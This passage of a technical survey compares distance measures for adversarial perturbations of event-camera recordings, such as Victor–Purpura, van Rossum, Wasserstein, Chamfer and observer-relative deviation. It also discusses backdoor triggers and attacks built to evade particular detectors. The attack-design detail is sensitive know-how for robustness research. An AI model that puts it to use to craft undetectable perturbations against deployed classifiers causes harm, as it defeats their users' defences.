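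Suppose a pixel has events at 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds. Attack A deletes one of them, and attack B delays all three by 1 millisecond. On a grid with 1-millisecond bins, A has an L0 count of 1 and B has a count of 6, two for each delay. With 10-millisecond bins starting at zero, A still has a count of 1, but B has a count of 0. If B moved the events 1 millisecond earlier instead, its count would be 2 because the events would cross bin boundaries.

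The Victor–Purpura distance does not depend on bin boundaries. It is 1 for A and 3q for B, as long as q is at most 2 per millisecond. B is therefore the smaller perturbation if q is below 1/3 per millisecond and the larger one if q is above that.

The distance is easy to compute for one pair of trains. Let G(i, j) be the cost of turning the first i spikes of one train, at times a₁, a₂, …, into the first j spikes of the other, at times b₁, b₂, …. Then G(i, 0) = i and G(0, j) = j. Otherwise, G(i, j) is the smallest of three sums:

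- to delete the spike at aᵢ: 1 + G(i−1, j)
- to insert the spike at bⱼ: 1 + G(i, j−1)
- to move the spike from aᵢ to bⱼ: q·|aᵢ − bⱼ| + G(i−1, j−1)

Filling in the table of all these costs takes about m × n steps.

Taking the minimum also resolves an ambiguity in retiming budgets. Moving events from bins 2 and 3 to bins 3 and 4 can count as two one-bin moves or one two-bin move, but the Victor–Purpura distance is the same either way.

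One weakness is that a uniform delay produces a larger distance when there are more events. Delaying all 100 events at a pixel by 1 millisecond gives a distance of 100q, although the pattern stays the same. Victor and Purpura also define a distance on the intervals between spikes, which adds q for each unit of time by which an interval is lengthened or shortened. The same delay then gives a distance of at most 2q, because it changes only the intervals before the first event and after the last. This version may suit an observer who has no clock to compare the recording with.

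### Choosing the time scale

Neuroscience papers use widely different values of q. *Blindfold learning of an accurate neural metric* (2017) uses 13 per second, the value that best separated its neural responses. The simulations in *A new class of metrics for spike trains* (2012) mostly use 0.2 per millisecond, or 200 per second, about 15 times as high.

These two values of q would rank attacks on N-MNIST in opposite orders. SpikeFool added and removed about 222 events per recording, for a distance of about 222. A hypothetical retiming attack might move 400 isolated events by one 30-millisecond bin each. At 13 per second, each move adds 0.39 to the distance, for a total of 156, which is smaller than SpikeFool's. At 0.2 per millisecond, a move would add 6, but deleting and reinserting the event adds only 2, so the total is 800. The order switches where 1/q is about 54 milliseconds.

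Victor and Purpura chose q by testing how well the distance grouped responses to the same stimulus. They assigned each spike train to the stimulus whose other responses were closest to it on average, then measured how much information the assignments gave about the true stimuli. In simulations where only the firing rate differed between stimuli, q = 0 worked best.

The same procedure could use the class labels of event recordings. On N-MNIST, where timing carries little information about the digit, it would probably give a low q, so moving events in time would add almost nothing to the distance. This would be reasonable if the budget is only meant to keep the correct label unchanged, but the distance would not measure how hard the change is to make or to notice.

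*Millisecond-Scale Motor Encoding in a Cortical Vocal Area* divides the distance by the total number of spikes in both trains, which moves the switching point again. In the three-event example, A's distance becomes 1/5 and B's becomes 3q/6, so the order switches at q = 0.4 per millisecond instead of 1/3.

Even when q is fixed, perturbations of equal size can have very different effects. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, tested every way of moving one count by one 5-millisecond bin in 100 spoken commands, or 725,070 changes in all, each with the same Victor–Purpura distance on the grid. Average accuracy under a random move rose slightly, from 84.00 to 84.54 percent. But 13 of the 84 commands the network had classified correctly were vulnerable to at least one such move, and five commands accounted for 93 percent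 of the harmful moves.

### The van Rossum distance

The van Rossum distance replaces each spike with a curve that jumps to 1 and then decays as exp(−t/τ), where τ is a time constant. Adding up the curves turns the two trains into functions f and g, and the squared distance is

D² = (1/τ) ∫ (f(t) − g(t))² dt

For one added spike, only its own curve remains in the difference, so

D² = (1/τ) ∫₀^∞ exp(−2t/τ) dt = 1/2

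If a spike instead moves by Δt, expanding the square gives 1/2 for the old position, 1/2 for the new one, and a cross term for the overlap of the two curves:

D² = 1/2 + 1/2 − (2/τ) ∫_{Δt}^∞ exp(−t/τ) · exp(−(t − Δt)/τ) dt = 1 − exp(−Δt/τ)

A very short move therefore counts for almost nothing, and a very long one counts as 1, the same as a separate deletion and insertion. A move counts as much as one added spike when Δt is about 0.69τ.

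In the three-event example, attack A has a squared distance of 1/2 for every τ. Attack B's squared distance is larger than A's when τ is below about 5.3 milliseconds and smaller when τ is above that. Under the Victor–Purpura distance, the order of the two attacks switches at 1/q = 3 milliseconds, so a time scale that suits one distance does not necessarily suit the other.

Clustering added spikes also increases the van Rossum distance but not the Victor–Purpura distance. Ten spikes added far apart have a squared van Rossum distance of 5. If they are almost simultaneous, their curves add up to one that is about ten times as high, and the squared distance is about 50. The Victor–Purpura distance is 10 in both cases. The van Rossum distance's sensitivity to clustering could be an advantage if clusters of events at one pixel are easier to notice than scattered events.

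Papers need to state whether they report D or D². *Which spike train distance is most suitable* (2017) defines the distance as the integral without a square root. That version violates the triangle inequality. Adding one spike to a train moves it a distance of 1/2, and adding a second spike at the same time point moves it another 1/2, but the final train is at distance 2 from the original.

### The Wasserstein distance

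The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats events as piles of material and measures the least work needed to turn one arrangement into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. The basic version cannot create or remove material, so both arrangements must have the same total.

Sihn and Kim (2019), in *A Spike Train Distance Robust to Firing Rate Changes*, meet this requirement by giving each of the N spikes in a train a weight of 1/N. If F(t) and G(t) are the shares of each train's spikes that have occurred by time t, the distance is

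W₁ = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

For trains with equal numbers of spikes, this measure is the average distance a spike has to move. It is exactly 1 millisecond for attack B. For attack A, it is 3.3 milliseconds if the attack deletes the middle event and 5 if it deletes the last, because the remaining events gain weight and some of that weight has to move.

Because of the normalisation, the distance can stay small even when many events are added. Sihn and Kim compare a train with spikes at 0, 1 and 10 to one with spikes at 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1, 10 and 10.1. The second train has twice as many spikes, but the distance between the two is only 0.05. This suits their purpose, which is to compare timing regardless of firing rate, but it makes the distance unsuitable as the only limit on an attack, because an attacker could duplicate every event without increasing the distance.

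Empty trains are another difficulty, which Sihn and Kim handle by treating an empty train as if it had spikes spread evenly over the recording. An average N-MNIST recording has only about 1.8 events per combination of pixel and polarity, so computing a separate distance for each combination would often require this convention.

Unbalanced versions of optimal transport keep the original totals and add a fixed penalty for creating or removing material. If each event has weight 1, moving it adds q per unit of time, and creating or removing it adds 1, the result is the Victor–Purpura distance. A high penalty for extra events makes additions count heavily, while a low one means that replacing an event adds less to the distance than moving it far.

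*EventDiffusion* (2026), which evaluates artificially generated event recordings, has a simpler rule for missing events. It normalises the events of each polarity separately before calculating the Wasserstein distance, and assigns a distance of 1 if a polarity is missing. A recording with a single "darker" event avoids that penalty for the "darker" polarity, so the number of events needs a separate check.

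### T-Backdoor's measurements

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters some of the training data so that the model learns to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger is present. *T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) uses triggers that only rearrange the time frames of event recordings. "Rate" changes the playback speed, "Latency" delays the recording by one or more frames, and "Jitter" swaps pairs of frames.

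They argue that these triggers are harder to detect than earlier ones, which insert a patch of events. To show this, they compare clean and poisoned recordings by three measures. Let pₜ and rₜ be the shares of a recording's events in frame t before and after poisoning:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σₜ pₜ·log(pₜ/(rₜ + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero
- Wasserstein distance: the least work needed to turn the shares pₜ into rₜ, with distance measured in frames
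- Total spike change: the difference in the number of events, divided by the original number

KL divergence compares the shares frame by frame, so its value does not depend on how far apart in time two frames are. It is also asymmetric and therefore not a metric.

The published Wasserstein distances for a static patch are 17.94 on N-MNIST, 247.50 on CIFAR10-DVS and over 500 on N-Caltech101. These cannot be distances between normalised shares, because the researchers mainly used ten frames, and moving the whole recording from the first frame to the last would give a distance of only 9.

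The KL divergence of 23.45 for the static patch on N-MNIST does not fit the formula either. If a trigger only adds events, each frame's share of the total can shrink at most by the factor by which the total grows, so the divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of that factor. To reach 23.45, the trigger would have to multiply the number of events by about 15 billion.

Miah and colleagues may have compared the frame counts as unordered lists of numbers, as they do in a separate anomaly score. The Wasserstein distance of 17.94 on N-MNIST would then mean that the number of events per frame differs by about 18 on average, or 4.3 percent of the 417 events in an average frame. A CIFAR10-DVS frame has at least about 10,000 events, so the distance of 247.50 on that dataset would be at most about 2.5 percent. Relative to the number of events per frame, the change would therefore be smaller on CIFAR10-DVS,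 although the researchers interpret the higher distance as a more pronounced anomaly.

Jitter scores zero on all three measures and all three datasets. Swapping frames cannot change the total, but it should change the other two measures unless the swapped frames hold equal numbers of events. For example, if frames 0 and 5 held 5 and 12 percent of the events, swapping them would give a Wasserstein distance of 0.35 under the printed formula.

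The result should be zero if the comparison ignores the order of the frames, or if the researchers cut the recordings into frames with equal numbers of events. The Latency results suggest that they did cut them this way. The Latency trigger repeats the first frame and drops frames from the end, yet it changed the total number of events on N-MNIST by only 0.09 percent, or about four events.

With equal frames, the measures can be low even when a recording has changed drastically. At the slowest Rate setting, 0.1, a ten-frame recording becomes ten copies of its first frame. The other nine frames are lost, but the total and the share of events in each frame stay almost the same. The low scores therefore show that a detector based on frame counts would miss the triggers, even though the recordings may have changed a great deal.

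### Distances between point sets

Some networks skip the grid and read a recording as a cloud of points with coordinates x, y and t. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams*, attack such networks by moving existing events in space and time without changing their polarity. Their attack, ST-ADV, spreads each change to neighbouring events and penalises the average distance from each altered event to the nearest original one:

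(1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖x′ᵢ − xⱼ‖₂

This is a one-sided Chamfer distance. The usual Chamfer distance adds the average in the opposite direction, from each original event to the nearest altered one. The Hausdorff distance takes the largest nearest-neighbour distance in either direction instead of an average. In the three-event example, with attack A deleting the middle event, the results in milliseconds are:

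| Distance | A: one event deleted | B: all three delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered to original, average | 0 | 1 |
| Original to altered, average | 3.3 | 1 |
| Chamfer, both directions | 3.3 | 2 |
| Hausdorff | 10 | 1 |

The one-sided version does not register deletions. ST-ADV keeps the number of events fixed, but several events can still move to the same place. If every event moved onto a single original event, the penalty would be zero even though the recording had collapsed to a point. Even the two-sided version does not register duplicates.

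Ren and colleagues therefore also report the L2 distance, which compares each event's new position with its original one. In their results on N-Caltech101 against the EventMamba network, the ranking of two attacks depends on which distance is used. ST-ADV and a point-cloud version of Carlini and Wagner's attack both succeeded on every input. ST-ADV moved events less on average, with a Chamfer distance of 0.000021 against 0.000039 and an L2 distance of 0.24 against 0.34. But its worst case was more than twice as large, with a Hausdorff distance of 0.00116 against 0.00054.

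They also measure the average change in timestamps as a share of the recording's length. On N-MNIST, ST-ADV's average against EventMamba was 1.27 percent, or 3.8 milliseconds if the input covers the full 300 milliseconds. The other attack's average was 1.24 percent. These digital perturbations can move an event by a fraction of a pixel, which no event camera can record, and rounding the positions could undo some of the changes.

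### Pixels, polarity and time on one scale

A distance between whole recordings must also account for events that move from one pixel to another. If we sum separate Victor–Purpura distances for each pixel, such a move adds 2 to the distance, 1 for the deletion and 1 for the insertion, even if the two pixels are adjacent. Pooling the events of all pixels removes this penalty, so an attacker could scramble the image without increasing the distance.

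Victor and Purpura suggest adding an amount C to the distance for each spike reassigned to another neuron, or here, to another pixel. With C = 0 the events are effectively pooled across pixels, and with C at 2 or more reassigning never shortens the distance. A single C would treat a move to a neighbouring pixel the same as a move across the image, but their definition also allows a different value for every pair. For camera data, C could increase with the distance between pixels.

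A distance between event streams must also account for polarity. *On Quasi-Isometry of Threshold-Based Sampling* (2018) extends the Victor–Purpura distance to positive and negative events by combining the positive events of each train with the negative events of the other and comparing the two combined trains. Reversing an event's polarity adds 2 to the distance. But if an attacker inserts a "brighter" event and a "darker" one a millisecond apart, the pair adds q, the same as moving one event by a millisecond. This makes sense if opposite events cancel out, but a network that receives them on separate channels will process both.

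Point-set distances that put pixels and milliseconds on common axes require the same choice. *Learning to Remove Lens Flare in Event Camera* (2025) rescales position, time and polarity to a range of 0 to 100 within 20-millisecond segments. On a camera about 200 pixels wide, moving an event sideways by one pixel would count as much as delaying it by 0.1 milliseconds, and reversing its polarity as much as delaying it by the full 20. With 100-millisecond segments, one pixel would be equivalent to 0.5 milliseconds, so the relative weight of space and time depends on the segment length the researcher chooses.

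Another approach extends the van Rossum distance to space by replacing each event with a smooth bump in x, y and t. *Flow-Based Visual Stream Compression for Event Cameras* (2024) uses such a distance to evaluate compressed recordings. It splits the recordings into blocks to keep the calculation manageable, so an event shifted across a block boundary counts as a deletion in one block and an addition in the next.

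A more elaborate distance does not necessarily better predict how much a change affects a model. Rezaee, Brites and Ascenso (2026), in *Lossy Event Compression*, compared measures of compression damage to event recordings, including this kernel distance and several based on nearest neighbours. They found that existing measures did not reliably predict how much performance fell in tasks such as object detection. Measures that convert both recordings to binary frames and distinguish lost events from spurious ones did better. Compression errors are not chosen to mislead a model, so the result may not hold for attacks.

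### Use as attack budgets

Spike-train distances have so far had little influence on how researchers limit attacks on event data. Bagheri and colleagues used Hamming distance for their attacks on spiking networks in 2018, and the later attacks by Büchel, Yao, Yu and their colleagues use counts, penalties on counts, or shifts. *Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks* (2023) uses the Victor–Purpura distance, but to measure how much an attack changes the activity of units inside the network. The "spike train distance" in *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) also describes a perturbation's effect on the network rather than the size of the change to the input.

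The best example of a transport distance that limits an attack comes from other kinds of event sequences. Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*, attack models that predict the time and type of the next event in data such as online shopping records. For sequences of equal length, they define the distance as

Σᵢ ( |(t′ᵢ − t′₁) − (tᵢ − t₁)| + ρ·[the i-th events differ in type] )

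where the bracket is 1 if the types differ and 0 otherwise, and ρ sets the price of a mismatch. Because the formula measures times from the first event, a uniform delay such as attack B has a distance of zero. A small delay that makes two events of different types change places costs at least 2ρ.

The attack adds the distance to its objective as a penalty instead of enforcing a strict limit. But the researchers leave out the subtraction of the first event's time when they compute this penalty, so it counts a uniform delay, which the distance as defined ignores. The attack therefore minimises a somewhat different quantity from the one they define as its size.

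Chakraborty and colleagues could not set the other attacks to exactly the same distance, but kept them all within 10 percent of it. On the shopping data, their attack cut the model's accuracy at predicting event types from 43.7 to 9.2 percent when the attacker knew the model, while the best of the other attacks cut it to 18.4 percent. A comparison of attacks on camera recordings could use the same method, but would be harder because an attacker may also insert and delete events.

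## Size as what an observer can see

Spike-train and point-set distances compare complete lists of events, but many models and detectors receive only an array with coarser timing. If a perturbation leaves that array unchanged, they cannot react to it, however far the events have moved. Dipu and colleagues therefore argue that a perturbation can be stealthy only to a particular observer, meaning any model, detector or person that receives a particular representation of the recording.

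In the main experiments on DVS Gesture, two models process the same recordings at different time resolutions. The network under attack receives 160 fine time bins, each lasting about 42 milliseconds on average. The other model, the observer, receives 20 windows of about 340 milliseconds, each the sum of eight consecutive bins. If an attacker moves an event from bin 3 to bin 7, the event stays in the first window, so the attacked network's input changes but the observer's remains identical.

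No detector that receives only the 20 windows can detect such a change. Even one that makes random choices will flag the attacked recordings no more often than the clean ones. This holds for every possible detector with that input, whereas a test against existing detectors covers only those detectors.

The attacker still has a lot of freedom because, for each pixel, polarity and window, only the sum of eight counts has to stay the same. Seven of the eight can vary independently, so the observer cannot see changes along 87.5 percent of the independent directions in which the fine grid can change. Real attacks have less freedom because event counts must be non-negative whole numbers.

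### Relative deviation

Let A(X) be the array that observer A receives from the original recording X, and A(X′) the array after the attack. The relative deviation is

D_A(X, X′) = ‖A(X′) − A(X)‖₁ / ‖A(X)‖₁

For event counts, the numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all windows, and the denominator is the original number of events. Suppose a pixel emits five "brighter" events, in fine bins 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. Bins 1 to 8 form one window and bins 9 to 16 the next, so the observer receives the counts 3 and 2:

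| Change | New counts | D_A |
|---|---|---|
| Bin 2 to bin 7 | 3, 2 | 0 |
| Bin 8 to bin 9 | 2, 3 | 0.4 |
| Bin 8 to bin 9, and bin 11 to bin 6 | 3, 2 | 0 |
| One event added in bin 16 | 3, 3 | 0.2 |

Moving an event five bins without crossing the boundary adds nothing to D_A here. Moving it one bin across the boundary adds 0.4, twice as much as inserting a new event. If two events cross in opposite directions, their contributions to D_A cancel out.

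D_A is not a metric on recordings, because different recordings can have a distance of zero. This is intentional, since the observer cannot tell such recordings apart. With most measures, it would be a loophole for attackers.

A positive D_A is much weaker evidence. Calculating it requires the original recording, but a detector in use has only the altered one, so it may miss a perturbation with a large D_A if the altered array looks like an ordinary recording.

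### Four ways to count a success

Dipu and colleagues report four success rates, all as shares of the recordings that the network classified correctly before the attack:

- Raw success: the ordinary attack success rate.
- Success under an observer tolerance, SC-ASR_A(τ): the network misclassifies the altered recording, and D_A is at most τ.
- Success within a time displacement, A(ε): the network misclassifies it, and the timestamps change by at most ε on average. The A in this name does not refer to the observer.
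- Undetected success, UASR_α: the network misclassifies it, and a given detector does not flag it. The researchers set the detector's threshold in advance so that it should flag a share α of clean recordings.

The average in A(ε) appears to cover only the events that moved, because when every moved event shifted by one fine bin, the reported average was 42.46 milliseconds, the length of one bin. An attacker could therefore lower the average by adding short moves. If one event moves eight bins, the average is 8 bins, but moving seven other events by one bin each lowers it to about 1.9 bins. The limit on the number of moved events restricts how many short moves an attacker can add, but does not rule them out.

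Earlier research on images has also measured undetected success. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) proposes measuring the share of attacks that succeed and go undetected, because a detector does not need to catch attacks that fail. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reports the same kind of rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. A rate of 94 percent could mean that the model misclassified 94 percent of inputs and the detector caught none, or that the model misclassified all of them and the detector caught 6 percent.

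How often an attack succeeds undetected depends on the detector as well as the attack. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that attacks fooled a classifier without detection on 77 to 79 percent of inputs when one detector worked alone, and on less than 7 percent with a second component added.

### Three retiming attacks under an observer tolerance

Dipu and colleagues compared three attacks that only move events in time. Their own attack, which they call Null, keeps every event within its window. Free retiming has no such restriction. The third is the attack by Yu and colleagues, with its budget on the number of events moved. All three had a nominal limit of 10 percent of the events. The target was a convolutional spiking network, which the researchers trained three times from different random starting points. The average success rates in percent were:

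| Tolerance τ | Yu and colleagues | Free retiming | Within-window retiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 81.56 |
| 0.19 | 23.42 | 0.99 | 81.56 |
| 0.195 | 41.20 | 59.93 | 81.56 |
| 0.20 | 62.34 | 95.06 | 81.56 |
| 0.205 | 80.11 | 95.06 | 81.56 |
| No limit (raw success) | 100 | 95.06 | 81.56 |

The within-window attack has the same score in every row because its D_A is always zero. It is the best of the three attacks up to a tolerance of 0.195 and the worst without a limit.

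Free retiming's score jumps just below 0.20 because of its budget. An event that moves to another window lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. If 10 percent of the events do this and none of the changes cancel, D_A is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. Free retiming cannot exceed that value without breaking its budget, so all its successes pass at 0.20. Few pass at 0.19 because nearly every event it moves ends up in another window. In the one training run where the researchers measured displacement, its average shift was 2.6 seconds, more than seven windows.

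The attack by Yu and colleagues exceeded 0.20 on more than a third of the recordings, which is possible only if it moved more than 10 percent of the events. This is probably because its budget counts occupied cells, not single events. The attacks therefore moved different numbers of events under the same nominal budget.

The ranking of the attacks changes entirely within a narrow range of τ. In the one training run with results for more tolerances, neither of the other two attacks ever succeeded at 0.15, but both outperformed the within-window attack at 0.21. Nobody has shown that an observer would react differently to deviations of 0.19 and 0.21. In that run, the model that received the 20 windows changed its answer on only 2.5 percent of the recordings altered by the attack of Yu and colleagues and 3.8 percent of those altered by free retiming, although both attacks produced a mean deviation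 of almost 0.2.

### The same attacks ranked by distance in time

The researchers calculated success within a time displacement for one of the three training runs, in which within-window retiming had a raw success rate of 74.90 percent:

| Mean displacement of at most | Yu and colleagues | Free retiming | Within-window retiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 7.11% | 0% | 51.88% |
| 300 ms | 68.20% | 0% | 74.48% |
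| 404 ms | 96.65% | 0% | 74.48% |
| 3,000 ms | 100% | 74.48% | 74.90% |

Within-window retiming leads when the limit is 200 or 300 milliseconds, but the attack by Yu and colleagues leads at 404. An event can move at most seven fine bins without leaving its window, which is about 297 milliseconds in a recording of average length. Raising the limit above 300 therefore hardly helps the within-window attack.

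Free retiming ranks above the attack by Yu and colleagues at observer tolerances of 0.195 and 0.20, but it never succeeds at 404 milliseconds. D_A does not distinguish a move to the next window from a move to the other end of the recording, so an observer tolerance does not penalize free retiming for moving events by seconds.

Events can also move far in time when the deviation is exactly zero. The within-window attack moved events by 179.5 milliseconds on average, far more than the timing errors of an event camera. When the researchers capped every move at one fine bin, the attack's success rate on the spiking network fell from 75.7 to 34.7 percent. On a gated recurrent network, a non-spiking model that also processes the bins in order, it stayed at 98.7 percent.

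### Undetected success

For the same training run, Dipu and colleagues added two attacks that can also insert or delete events, adapted from those of Yao and colleagues and Lun and colleagues. They ran a detector on all five:

| Attack | Raw success | Success at τ = 0 | Undetected success | Mean D_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 98.7% | 0.198 |
| Free retiming | 94.6% | 0% | 92.1% | 0.194 |
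| Within-window retiming | 74.9% | 74.9% | 73.6% | 0 |
| Yao and colleagues | 64.0% | 0% | 35.6% | 0.523 |
| Lun and colleagues | 40.6% | 0% | 40.6% | 0.010 |

The detector gave attacked recordings a higher suspicion score than clean ones 93 percent of the time for the attack by Yao and colleagues, but only 43 to 51 percent of the time for the other four attacks, where guessing would give 50 percent. The undetected success rates of those four are therefore close to their raw success rates. This detector could not recognize them, but another might.

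The results also show that D_A is a poor substitute for a detector test. Two attacks with a deviation of nearly 0.2 escaped detection about as well as one with a deviation of zero. As the maximum shift for free retiming gradually increased, D_A rose from 0.04 to 0.19, but the detection rate did not rise steadily.

A detector can also receive timing information without using it. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoor triggers that change only the timestamps of events, for example by squeezing all of a recording's events into one of 16 time bins. One detector received the full sequence of bins and overlaid it with clean recordings, but caught at most 2 percent of the triggers in nearly all tests. A simple check of each bin's share of the events caught every squeezed recording. Both detectors used a threshold set for 1 percent false alarms.

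Another detector examined the time-averaged firing rates of the network's units and still found all the squeezed recordings in two of six combinations of network and dataset. A change in timing can affect these rates because the network processes the timing before the detector averages the firing.

### Shifted and finer windows reveal the change

A perturbation that is invisible to one observer can be visible to another with different windows. Dipu and colleagues took the recordings altered by their within-window attack and calculated D_A again for other observers:

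| Observer | Mean D_A |
|---|---|
| Original windows of eight bins | 0 |
| Windows shifted by one bin | 0.081 |
| Windows shifted by two bins | 0.116 |
| Windows shifted by four bins | 0.137 |
| Windows of four bins | 0.144 |

The attack moved at most 10 percent of the events, so D_A could not exceed 0.20 for any of these observers. D_A was 0.144 for half-length windows, so at least 72 percent of the moved events crossed the middle of their original window.

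About 97.5 percent of randomly drawn window schedules revealed a change. In a separate simulation with periodic changes in the event rate, a detector had to be given the random schedule to benefit from it. A detector that was not given the schedule did no better than chance.

An attacker who knows about several observers can try to hide from all of them. For each added set of shifted windows, the attacker must keep one more sum unchanged for every eight bins. The share of invisible directions therefore falls from 87.5 percent with one set to 75 percent with two and 62.5 percent with three. The attack's success rate on the convolutional spiking network fell from 74.9 to 61.9 and then 37.2 percent. However, the gated recurrent network remained almost completely vulnerable, and the researchers do not present more observers as a complete defence.

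The observer can also be a person. *Hardware, Algorithms, and Applications of the Neuromorphic Vision Sensor* (2025) notes that summing events into frames shows them in a form familiar to people. Someone who watched the 20 windows as frames, at about three frames per second, would see no difference after the within-window attack. At an ordinary 30 frames per second, each frame would cover 33 milliseconds, less than one fine bin, so most moved events would appear in a different frame. The researchers did not test whether people would notice.

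### Other representations miss other changes

Grids of event counts are only one kind of input. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Event Camera Representation Learning*, describe what several others keep and discard, and from these definitions one can work out which changes an observer would miss:

- A time surface stores only how long ago each pixel last emitted an event. An observer that receives it once, at the end of the recording, would miss the deletion of every earlier event.
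- Some grids add the polarities together, counting a "brighter" event as +1 and a "darker" one as −1. An attacker could insert one of each in the same cell without changing the sum.
- Some grids divide each event between the two nearest time bins, in proportion to how close it is to each. Moving one event then always changes the grid, but moving two events at the same pixel by equal amounts in opposite directions may not.
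- A point cloud keeps every event's position and time, so the observer would miss only changes smaller than the rounding of the coordinates.

A very large edit can therefore produce zero deviation. If each pixel emitted ten events, an attacker could delete 90 percent of the recording without changing the final time surface, so an observer tolerance does not replace a count of changed events.

### The choice of observer decides the ranking

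The results at τ = 0 depend on the decision to use windows of eight bins. For two other observers, the scores follow directly from the definitions:

| Observer | Yu and colleagues | Free retiming | Within-window retiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window for the whole recording | 100% | 95.06% | 81.56% |
| 20 windows of eight bins | 0% | 0% | 81.56% |
| All 160 fine bins | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Retiming leaves the total at each pixel unchanged, so for an observer that sums the whole recording, every success counts at τ = 0 and within-window retiming comes last. An observer with all 160 bins receives the same input as the attacked network, so any attack that changes the network's answer must also change what this observer receives.

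Yu and colleagues rely on the first kind of observer when they write that their retiming "does not change any frame-wise intensity or rate statistics". The claim is true of totals over the whole recording, but their attack changes the counts in the 20 windows, with a mean deviation of 0.198.

The criterion is too easy to meet when the observer's window is very long. Riaño and colleagues' triggers do not change the sum over the whole recording, so the L0 count and L∞ distance between the sums are both zero. But when the researchers compared N-MNIST recordings frame by frame, a standard image-similarity score fell to between 0.20 and 0.26, where 1 means the images are identical. They call their claim of stealth "representation-specific". Playing a recording of an arm rotation backwards would also leave the sum unchanged, but it could change the correct label.

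The 20-window observer is a more reasonable choice for DVS Gesture. The model that received only those windows classified 93.81 percent of clean gestures correctly, so the windows contain enough information to recognize most gestures. Retiming events within a window leaves the model's input unchanged, so the correct label has probably stayed the same. The number of moved events gives no evidence about whether the label has changed.

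Shorter windows leave less room for attack. On N-MNIST, the researchers used windows of 20 milliseconds. With 10 percent of events moved, within-window retiming succeeded on only 4.1 percent of the digits for a convolutional spiking network, but on 61.2 percent for a gated recurrent network. Window length may not explain the whole difference from the gesture results, because timing also matters less for these digits than for gestures. A success rate at τ = 0 is hard to interpret unless the paper also states the window length.

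*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) limits how statistically detectable an attack is, which avoids naming a single observer. The paper studies agents that make a series of decisions. Automated methods found its attacks harder to detect, and so did people in a small study. A similar limit for event recordings would require a statistical model of normal recordings, while D_A needs only the original and altered arrays.

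### A tolerance applied afterwards

Within-window retiming does best at τ = 0, as expected, because Dipu and colleagues designed it to keep D_A at zero. The other attacks had different goals, and the researchers applied the tolerance only after generating them.

The low scores of free retiming also reflect its settings. In the detailed results, it had no success at tolerances of 0.05 or 0.15. But when the researchers limited its shifts to two fine bins, still moving about 10 percent of the events, the mean D_A was 0.042 and raw success was 37.7 percent. With a limit of eight bins, the mean D_A was 0.142 and raw success was 64.9 percent. Free retiming can make every move available to the within-window attack, so an ideal version, adjusted to each tolerance, would never score lower than that attack.

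The researchers acknowledge this, calling the comparison descriptive and saying that finding the best possible trade-off between success and deviation would require re-optimising each attack at every tolerance. For a direct comparison, they ran a second search method with the same allowed moves as within-window retiming. It succeeded on 84.50 percent of the gestures, against 81.56 percent for the first method, so the vulnerability does not depend on one particular search. The result does not show how well the method of Yu and colleagues would do if adapted to keep the windows unchanged.

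They also ran a control that Yu and colleagues did not. For the gated recurrent network, they applied the same set of shifts to randomly chosen events in each recording. The attack's success rate fell from 98.7 to 2.2 percent, so the damage came from the choice of events, not the amount of movement.

Requiring exact equality can exclude attacks that come very close to it. The attack adapted from Lun and colleagues changed the 20 windows by only 1 percent on average, while the one adapted from Yao and colleagues changed them by 52 percent, yet both score zero at τ = 0. With a tolerance of a few percent, most of the first attack's successes would probably count.

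The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can edit timestamps after the camera has recorded them. Dipu and colleagues limit their claims to such digital changes. They did not test whether an attacker could manipulate the scene or the lighting while keeping every count in every window unchanged, as the guarantee would require.

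## Texts, graphs and software features

Text, graphs and the features that malware detectors extract from programs are also discrete data, and researchers who attack models of them have likewise started by counting changes. The count measures changes to the model's input, not to what the input represents. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, changing two links can cut a person off from a network, and one small addition to a program can alter many features.

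### Edit distance

An L0 count compares two inputs position by position. This works for images and grids because their size stays the same, but an edit can change the length of a text. For example, adding an "o" to "good film" gives "goood film". The first three characters still match, but the next six do not, and the tenth has no counterpart, so the count is seven even though only one character was added.

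Levenshtein edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The Victor–Purpura distance applies the same idea to spike trains, with spikes moved in time instead of characters replaced.

As with that distance, a table of lowest costs gives the result. Steps down (deletions) and to the right (insertions) cost 1, and diagonal steps cost 1 if the two letters differ and nothing if they match. For "flaw" and "lawn":

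| | start | l | a | w | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **f** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **l** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **a** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **w** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The distance, in the bottom right corner, is 2, one for deleting the "f" and one for adding an "n". Counting the positions where the letters differ would give 4, because all four do.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains why Lp norms do not directly apply to text and notes that Levenshtein distance satisfies all the rules for a metric. Levenshtein distance is symmetric because a deletion can undo any insertion. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, point out that symmetry fails if the attacker may delete but not insert. For example, such an attacker can turn "flaw" into "law" with one deletion but cannot reverse the change.

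Edits can also be counted in words or in tokens, which are the words and parts of words in a model's vocabulary. Inserting "not" into a sentence is one edit in words and four in characters, including the space, so papers have to state the unit along with the distance.

### Share of words changed and similarity of meaning

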